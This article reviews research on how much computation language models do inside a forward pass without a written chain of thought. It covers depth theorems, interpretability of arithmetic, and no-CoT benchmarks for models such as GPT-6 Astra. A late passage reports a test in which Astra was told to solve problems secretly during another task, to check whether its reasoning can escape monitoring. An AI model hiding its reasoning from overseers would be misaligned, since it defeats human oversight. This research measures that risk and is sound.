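Blank tokens give a model more positions to calculate at, but no more sequential steps between input and answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can compute exactly the problems in TC0. Extra positions could therefore help a model multiply two 100-digit integers, which have 10,000 products of digits to store, but could not help it track arbitrarily long lists of cup rearrangements unless TC0 equals NC1.

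Kevin Xu and Issei Sato (2025) compared written steps with latent thought, in which a model passes its internal state back through its layers without turning it into text. Latent thought needs about as many rounds as the problem has serial depth, since each round can carry out many operations in parallel. Written steps need about as many tokens as there are operations, if each token records one result. Adding the eight numbers would take three rounds of latent thought or seven written totals.

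Xu and Sato also found that written steps let a model sample from a large set of possible solutions, or estimate how many there are, in cases where a latent process without randomness cannot do so efficiently. This is because a model normally picks each written token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and later tokens can build on that choice.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover some recent models that mix attention with recurrent layers. These layers update a memory from one token to the next, so the chain of operations grows with the length of the input, even before the model writes anything. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that one design of this kind, the gated DeltaNet, can in a suitable form track any system with a fixed number of states.

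### What the theorems imply for a particular model

All these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give a length at which a particular model must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may easily solve even the hardest of these problems when the input is short. The theorems also concern solutions that are correct on every input, and a shallow circuit may still be right on nearly all inputs.

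Estimates of depth for actual models are more concrete. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, where L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream vector and S the number of tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the vector length would raise the depth by only 5 percent, while doubling the number of layers would double it. Models have become much larger without becoming much deeper. Among open-weight models that write chains of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none with a depth above 17,000. The figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B came from an automatic calculator, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found to overestimate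 depth by about 28 percent on earlier Gemma models.

OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping, which means running the same layers more than once, could quickly increase that depth. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, and running them ten times gives the same depth as 600.

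The estimate also depends on what counts as writing. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a whole draft at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts its depth at most at 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as readable text, and at most at 608,016 if they do not.

Even a depth of 5,000 tiny operations is far more than a well-designed circuit needs to multiply two four-digit numbers. If a model of that depth gets such a product wrong when it answers without writing out steps, the theorems cannot explain the error. The model may not have learned a suitable method, or its method may use many layers for each step.

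He and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed what each rotation does to each orientation, and asked for the final orientation after a series of rotations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model tested was right 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. Without written steps, every model scored 3 percent or less, even after four rotations. They did just as badly on the problem equivalent to a dial, which a shallow circuit can solve at any length. Yet the two-layer networks that He and colleagues trained for the task had tracked about eight rearrangements. The Qwen3 models may have used many of their layers to look up each rotation in the prompt, or may never have learned to combine rotations without writing out the steps.

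## How do networks calculate inside a single forward pass?

A network that immediately answers 95 to 36 + 59 may have calculated the sum or remembered it. To find out which, researchers examine the numbers inside the network, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. The addition methods they have found in networks have little in common with the column addition taught in school.

### Adding by rotation

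In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 113, 80 + 50 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible problems. It soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, it also became almost perfect on problems it had never seen, so by then it must have been calculating.

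The network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar method in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5 percent (GPT-J), 77.2 percent (Pythia-6.9B) and 98 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) right.

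These models represent each number by its position on four circles and a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the position on the line depends on the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix, because a circle stretched out along a line looks like a spring.

The sum 36 + 59 shows how this works. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. That puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees, once full turns are left out:

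216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°

The number at 180 degrees is 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each unit is 3.6 degrees:

129.6° + 212.4° = 342° = 95 × 3.6°

The second circle gives the whole answer, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95, so a small error would produce the wrong number. The first circle separates neighbouring numbers by 36 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use several circles for accuracy, much as people add with written digits instead of a slide rule.

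A network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and it cannot get the cosine of a total by adding two cosines. School trigonometry supplies the rule it needs:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For the circle of 10, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied gives each possible answer a higher score the closer its angle is to the total. It adds up the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. Removing these five speeds from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing the rest, about 95 percent of the possible speeds, slightly improved its performance.

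Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether language models use the helix by patching, which means inserting an internal state from one run of a model into another and seeing how the answer changes. They changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then inserted the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer 86 percent as much as inserting the complete internal state did.

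GPT-J uses many of its 28 layers to add two numbers. Attention brings the numbers together mostly in layers 9 to 14, layers 14 to 18 build the helix that represents their sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an output token. A second addition that depended on the first would be unlikely to start before layer 18 and would have to finish in the remaining layers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. Their evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other models, and the helix explained less when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

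Small networks can also multiply on a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that their method, which long looked quite different from addition, is addition in another form. On a clock with a limit of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² = 9, which wraps around to 2, and 3³ = 27, which wraps around to 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which wraps around to 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The paper reports that the network's internal numbers form a simple pattern once researchers sort them by exponent.

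### Partial rules and parallel paths

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that particular neurons apply, rather than a single method. For example, one neuron most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". They classed it under two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. No single rule has to identify the answer, because several rules together can narrow the possibilities to one number.

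The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to part of the circle of 10 will look like a rule about last digits, and one that responds to part of the circle of 100 will look like a rule about a range. The accounts differ on whether these rules add up to a general method. If the rules do not, a model should fail on sums they do not cover, even when those sums are no harder than others.

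Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths. One estimates the total. The other finds only the last digit, using a learned fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they can give the exact total even when the estimate is rough. For instance, if the estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

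Anthropic's researchers have since used the Jacobian lens to study where such paths meet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a component that responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. It then promotes answers ending in 95 and suppresses competing answers.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, Claude described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and Claude's training data included many such explanations, but nothing in its training required its own method to match them. Like the people who justified their choices in Wason's card puzzle, Claude described a sensible procedure that it had not used. Asking a model for its steps is therefore a poor way to learn how it calculates when it answers immediately.

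### How the Jacobian lens works

A network's internal state is easiest to interpret near the end of a forward pass, where it already resembles a prediction. An older method, the logit lens, takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final multiplication to it, skipping the remaining layers. This often produces nonsense in lower layers, because they encode information differently from the final layer.

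The Jacobian lens first translates the vector into the form that the final layer uses. To find the translation, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in the vector at one layer would change the final vector, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

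Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. J_ℓ is the translation matrix, W_U is the matrix in the model's own final multiplication, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts leaves out effects specific to one text, so the result is a list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output.

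*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was the start of a sentence about what "the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws" in later layers.

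A word on such a list might not affect the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replace one word's component of the internal state with another's and leave the rest unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" component with the "ant" component changed its answer from 8 to 6.

### Following 21 to 42 to 49

The same tools apply to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 first at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. To test whether the model calculated them in that order, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its internal states over many problems in which the first sum was 21, and over many in which it was some other number. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's state at each sampled layer in turn.

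Changing the first sum altered the final answer only at about the depth where the lens had ranked 21 first, and the same was true of 42 and 49. This is what one would expect if the model calculates the numbers in sequence, since changing the 21 would have no effect before the model has worked out the sum or after it has doubled it.

A second test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what the model does with each number. The researchers exchanged one item at a time and looked at whether the model gave the answer that the new item implied. In each of these cases it did:

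| Original item | Replacement | Implied calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Inserting 63 led to different answers depending on which number it replaced, so the model was not simply repeating the inserted number. It also seems to have combined "× 2" into a single idea, doubling, before applying it. The network prepares the operation separately from applying it, though a person might count both as one step.

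The lens shows much less of the first addition. Replacing 4 or 17 with other numbers had essentially no effect on the answer, although the total, 21, clearly mattered. The model must have added 4 and 17 in a form the lens does not detect, perhaps by one of the methods found for 36 + 59. Replacing the 7 had a partial effect. Most of the influence on the final answer passed through parts of the internal state that the lens cannot identify.

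The method generally works poorly with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude several kinds of questions about countries, months, animals and number words, and swapped the item in each question for another. At normal strength, the answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the part of its state that the lens can read, or it may represent them in a way that does not match individual number words.

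The lens can also detect only ideas that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Its readings are noisy in the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails there. A number's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model never calculated it, although a number that appears and changes the answer is good evidence of an intermediate result.

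### When the intermediate results seem to be missing

In *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, Yu (2024) looked for intermediate results in Qwen2.5-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba, and found few. The model was given chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and had to give the value of A immediately. The values in this chain are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, in that order.

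Yu trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict particular values from a model's internal state. At the end of the prompt, the probes could recover the starting value, the final answer and, to some extent, the second value, but they could hardly recover the third and fourth. The model still got 54 percent of these problems right, and Yu concludes that it skipped the middle steps and relied on experience.

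Small changes to the problems made the model much less accurate when it answered at once:

| Form of the problem | Three values, at once | Five values, at once | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 54% | 100% |
| Equations in reverse order | 71% | 14% | 100% |
| All values divided by 10 | 70% | 37% | 100% |

Neither change adds a calculation, so a model that reliably worked through each step should have done about equally well on all three. But the missing values do not mean that the model had memorised the answers, because it could have added the numbers it saw, 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9, in pairs or all together, without ever producing 3, 5 or 10. Yu also points out that the model may have encoded the middle values in a form that simple probes cannot read.

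In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a network either calculated step by step or used this kind of shortcut, depending on how they trained it. They trained GPT-2, an old and small design with 12 layers, from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions. They removed test problems that began with the same calculations as training problems, so the network could not recall intermediate results from training.

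When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network solved every problem of the lengths it was trained on. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and almost 90 percent of seven-step problems, although its training included none that long. Patching showed that the network calculated each result at the end of the corresponding equation and used it at the next equation, a few layers higher. When the researchers blocked its access to earlier equations, its accuracy fell to zero, but accuracy recovered quickly once the network could access the previous equation.

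When the equations came in varying orders, the network learned to string the visible numbers together instead. This works for many chains, but fails when a step subtracts the variable:

m = 16 − 5

z = 11 − m

b = z + 22

The correct values are 11, 0 and 22. The shortcut doesn't reverse the signs of the numbers in m when m is subtracted, so it calculates 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of the time, which suggests that those models also used the shortcut.

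A better parallel method could handle the minus sign just by reversing the signs of the numbers that make up m. The shortcut fails because of what the network learned rather than a lack of depth.

### What a model works out before it writes

When models can write out steps, as they normally can, they seem to put off most of the calculation until then. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer and position of nine open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In a typical problem, the model has to find A, given that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, so it must first calculate B (5) and then A (6).

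Before the models wrote anything, the best probe for each model correctly identified B in 29 to 67 percent of cases, and A in only 18 to 26 percent. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 percent of the time, or more if some digits are more common. Once the models were writing their steps, accuracy rose to between 93 and 100 percent, usually a few tokens before the number appeared in the text.

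Kudo and colleagues also patched internal states to test which ones affected the final answer. Patching states in the written steps could change the answer, especially near the end, but patching states from the model's first reading of the problem could not. In these problems, the written steps were therefore part of the calculation, and the models had not settled on an answer beforehand. In one version, the prompt included an equation for C that was irrelevant to the answer. Probes recovered C's value in at most 44 percent of cases, so the models apparently did not calculate values they did not need.

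A model can still do useful work before it writes anything, especially on word problems, which require choosing a calculation as well as carrying it out. In 2025, researchers tested these two skills separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models answered without writing out steps, they were much better at turning a story into the right expression than at doing the arithmetic, which caused the overwhelming majority of their errors. Writing out steps mainly improved the arithmetic.

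Patching suggested that the models use both skills in sequence within a single forward pass. They first form an abstract version of the problem, such as "subtract the second quantity from the first", then fill in the numbers and calculate. The researchers could transfer this abstract version from one problem to another. Claude's use of "doubled" in the bracketed sum looks similar, because the operation was present before the product.

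### Why the findings differ

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, notes that the field still has no unified theory of these mechanisms. However, much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from differences in the experiments.

One difference is the order of the information. When the equations come in the order needed, a network can calculate as it reads and leave each result at the corresponding position, as the GPT-2 network did. Yu looked only at the last position, where the intermediate results may never have been. In reverse order, the starting value comes last, so the network has to do the whole calculation in the few positions after it. This may be why Qwen2.5-72B dropped to 14 percent, since the order should not matter if a network is merely adding up the visible numbers.

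But position cannot be the whole explanation. Kudo and colleagues searched every position, and even when the equations came in a convenient order, Qwen2.5-7B had rarely worked out the two-step answer before it started writing. That model was much smaller than Yu's, and the examples in its prompt showed that it would be able to write the steps. A model that can calculate a value later has no need to do so early, so these experiments show when models usually calculate but are weaker evidence of what they could do if they had to answer immediately.

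Size matters too. Yu found that models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve such chains without writing out the steps, while those with about 70 billion solved more than half. Yet the 12-layer GPT-2 network did far better than the 80-layer Qwen model on longer chains, because it was trained only on this task and was always given the equations in the right order. Training can evidently make up for a large difference in depth on a narrow task.

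The form of the problem may also explain why the intermediate results 21 and 42 were visible in Claude. A network can often solve a chain of additions and subtractions by adding the numbers as written, but this doesn't work for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 because the doubling applies to both the 4 and the 17. Claude appears to have found 21 first, which takes one multiplication instead of two.

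## How many steps can current models take without writing them down?

Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which takes three operations, in one forward pass. To find out how many more steps models can take, researchers give them longer problems and have them answer without writing any steps first. The results depend heavily on the kind of problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved most competition mathematics problems this way, but fewer than a third of sudoku puzzles.

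### Making a model answer at once

Recent models normally write a chain of thought (CoT) before they reply, often where the user cannot see it. A tester has to turn this off and then check that it stayed off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) set Astra's reasoning effort to low and told it to start its reply with the answer, without planning, checking or using scratch space. OpenAI's interface, which counts the hidden tokens a model spends on reasoning, reported none in one batch of 71,000 answers.

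Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply and marking an answer wrong if it came back with reasoning. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt made the model reason much less often. The unusual set-up may lower the model's scores. The scores could also be too high, because the service that passed on the replies may have left out some of the reasoning, leading Greenblatt to count some answers as immediate when they were not.

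Long answers can also contain intermediate steps. A model can give a number in one or a few forward passes, but a computer program may take hundreds, and each line can serve as a written step towards the next. Astra solved 79 percent of a set of competition programming problems without a chain of thought, but this is weaker evidence of what a model can compute in one forward pass than a high score on questions with one-token answers. The team analysed its 31 sets of short-answer problems separately from the six that needed longer answers.

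Models can also get answers right by guessing. The usual correction subtracts the score that guessing would give and rescales the rest. Astra scored 89 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four choices each, so its corrected score is

(0.89 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.85

Memorised answers are harder to rule out, because competition problems and their solutions are widely available online and a model may have been trained on them. The best protection is to test models on newly written questions.

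A wrong answer given without written steps can also mislead, because the model might have failed even with them. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures in which each step combined two earlier results, and let the models write at length. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on procedures with five steps to 20 percent on those with 95. Many failures came from stopping early or leaving out steps rather than bad arithmetic. A model's score without written steps is therefore most informative about the need for them when the same model reliably solves the same problems by writing.

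### Competition mathematics and puzzles

Researchers often summarize such results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. In December 2025, Greenblatt tested models on competition mathematics, and Claude Opus 4.5 got half the problems right when they were ones that take people about 3.5 minutes.

Nine months later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these figures and the institute's warning that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate the estimate.

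The team that tested Astra on 37 sets of problems compared it with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5:

| Problems, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
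| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Unlike GPT-5.5, Astra got a new instruction that helped suppress reasoning. Astra also answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered each one eight times. The testers doubt that these differences changed the results much.

In KenKen, the player fills a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and each outlined group of cells gives a stated result, such as a sum of 7. The arithmetic is trivial for a model that gets 100 percent on arithmetic problems. But the right number for one cell often depends on the number in another, and a solver may have to try a number, follow its consequences and take it back, as in Sudoku. A competition problem may need only a short calculation once the solver finds the right method, and a model that has seen thousands of such problems may recognize the method immediately. The team did not test this explanation, but it would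 account for a model doing well on hard mathematics and badly on easy puzzles.

The team also estimated a separate horizon for each set of problems. Astra's was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics (95 percent interval 17 to 41 minutes), which roughly agrees with the institute's figure. Its horizon was 90 seconds on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen. The longest horizon is almost a hundred times the shortest, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to how many steps a model has to take.

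Written steps still matter for harder mathematics. In another test, OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but its working always showed up in its writing or tool use.

### Why the overall estimate is loose

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an overall range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. To get an overall horizon, the team fitted a curve to the success rates on all the short-answer problems together. In its simplest form the curve is

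p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

where p is the chance of a correct answer, t is the time people need, h is the horizon and a sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. For Astra's actual results, h came out at 2.5 hours and a at 0.276. That is a very flat curve. It predicts 80 percent success on one-minute problems, 50 percent on problems of two and a half hours and 27 percent on problems that take a person 96 hours.

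The curve is flat because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 sets and did badly on some others whose problems take people very little time. On a flat curve, a small change in accuracy changes the horizon a lot. If the success rate on problems that take people 2.5 hours were 55 percent instead of 50, the horizon would be about five hours. When the team repeatedly resampled the data to measure the uncertainty from chance, the interval for the horizon started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit.

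The test contained no four-day problems, and almost nobody would expect a model to solve a quarter of them in a single forward pass. The team therefore added ten hypothetical sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every problem wrong. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

The horizon depends on the invented sets. It is 1.6 hours with a single set of 32-hour problems, 43 minutes with three sets at 4, 8 and 16 hours, and 13 minutes with twenty sets starting at one hour.

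Critics objected that no data support the zeros the team assumed. The curve fitted to the real results gives Astra a success rate of about 52 percent on two-hour problems, where the team assumed zero. One critic would not have been surprised by 60 percent on problems of two to four hours, and preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, or at most that its horizon is somewhere above 8 minutes. The team replied that Astra already fails on many short puzzles, so a fuller test would surely have included long ones that it could not solve.

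The critics seem right about the upper limit, which comes mostly from the assumption. The lower limit has more support, since using no invented data and leaving out every set on which Astra's performance hardly varied gives about 9 minutes. But that figure also depends on how the sets are combined. When the sets are analyzed separately, the median for the 16 that yield a usable horizon is only about four minutes, although this leaves out everything Astra has mastered.

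GPT-5.5's overall horizon was 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes that contains Astra's whole range, so the scores on individual sets are better evidence of progress. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. Using data up to April 2026, the team had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

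### How a network links two facts

Steps are easier to count directly in questions that link several facts than to infer from how long a human takes to solve a problem. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the model must name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The first step is to recall that he died at 86, and the second is to recall that element 86 is radon. A model may know both facts and still get the question wrong.

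In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. The training data included every individual fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-hop questions during training. If that fact had appeared only by itself, the network stayed near chance however long training lasted.

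The reason is where the network looks up facts. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the linking item, such as the 86, by about layer 5, so the layers above must look up the second fact. But when a question asks for that fact alone, the lower layers look it up, and the upper layers only translate the result into an output. Training on single facts therefore stores them in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the linking item is ready.

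Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if the upper layers only translate, a simple linear formula should predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words, and the network became much better at the questions it had failed. Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four also solved the problem, because a fact learned in one half was then available in the other. This fits Biran and colleagues' finding that feeding a later layer's output back into an earlier layer corrects many two-hop failures.

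In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with ordinary sentences. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97 percent of single facts but correctly answered only about 1 percent of questions that required combining facts, such as when somebody's friend was born.

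Accuracy rose to as much as 76 percent for people in the extra training text when some or all of its sentences gave the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. When every sentence named the friend, accuracy did not improve, presumably because the model never had to identify the friend unaided. For people left out of the extra text, accuracy never rose above 2 percent, whatever the format. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone.

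Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can link facts about a person only if that person appeared in linked facts during training. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, and it is unclear whether the same limit applies to models trained on vast amounts of real text. Such text often refers to well-known people and places indirectly ("the Polish-born chemist", "the capital of France"), which may give large models the examples of linked facts that the small ones lacked.

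On real questions, the hops do not always become readable in order from lower to higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, by inserting their internal states into a separate prompt and having the model put them into words. On two-hop questions, the linking item became readable before the answer. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first linking item at layer 5.6.

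Liu and colleagues suggest that the last words of a question can call up likely answers directly, and that deeper layers then select among them. For instance, a question about a country's official language has only a few likely answers, whatever the rest of the question says. They report that Llama 3 answered 26 percent of the three-hop questions and 33 percent of the four-hop questions correctly. Four-hop questions should be harder for a model that has to work through every hop, so some of the correct answers probably came from shortcuts.

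### Two, three and four hops

Greenblatt designed a set of questions to make such shortcuts difficult. Each starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number then identifies something else, such as an element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in 1900 plus that many years. Some questions go on to ask for the state's flower or the winner's birthday. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered one that asks for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

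Every type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent, as would guessing the intermediate results. The facts in a chain have little connection to each other, so they are unlikely to have appeared together in a model's training data. Greenblatt also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", because that phrase is almost another name for Andrew Johnson and would reduce two hops to one.

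| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini got 46 and 18 percent. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

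That last drop is steeper than steadily accumulating errors would produce. Gemini's accuracy on three hops was 57 percent of its accuracy on two. If a fourth hop had cost the same proportion, it would still have been right about 19 percent of the time:

0.34 × 0.57 = 0.19

The longer questions also combine different kinds of facts, so the comparison is rough. But one would expect a sudden collapse if the model runs out of layers where it can look up facts.

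Results also depend on the choice of facts. With facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent on two-hop questions, while Gemini fell from 60 to 53 percent.

Recalling facts seems to be harder for models than chaining them together. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question, so Opus 4.5 only had to match each result to an entry in the text. It answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions. A model can probably search its prompt at many layers, but may be able to recall a stored fact at only some of them.

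### Adding facts and chaining them

A model can combine facts without chaining them if none depends on another. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and he proposed two questions as a test. The easier question is what uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death add up to. A model can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them to get 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

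Gao's harder question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to find the sum, 82, and then recall that element 82 is lead. Gemini was right 80 percent of the time with filler tokens. Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts, although it had easily solved a harder sum.

Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern:

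| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Current models can easily recall which element has a given atomic number. This becomes hard when they must first work out the number through two lookups and an addition, because few layers are then left to recall the element. The number of sequential steps explains this better than the amount of knowledge involved, since the harder question needs just one more fact.

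Greenblatt also had models add longer lists of facts, up to ten per question. They did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. A model can look up independent facts in the same layers, and adding the numbers in pairs takes few additional layers even for a long list. The models' difficulty with long lists suggests that they also have trouble keeping many retrieved numbers apart, or that they never learned to add so many at once.

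### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Astra can follow longer chains of facts than the models in Greenblatt's test. On 1,000 questions that required up to ten linked lookups, it made no mistakes, while GPT-5.5 got 63 percent right.

Chains of facts from memory are still harder for Astra. A researcher suspected that Astra had seen the mathematics problems in training, so they wrote 24 new prompts, mostly general-knowledge chains, and gave each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. Both models had to begin with the answer, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 replies from each. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Because the questions were new, the researcher no longer suspected that memorised answers explained Astra's results.

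One group of questions shows what happens as the chain of steps gets longer. In the shortest version, the model must work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The inventor is Nikola Tesla, "Tesla" has five letters, and element 5 is boron. Longer versions do not mention Belgrade, so the model has to identify the city first.

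| Starting point | What the model must find first | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Nothing | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | The national capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
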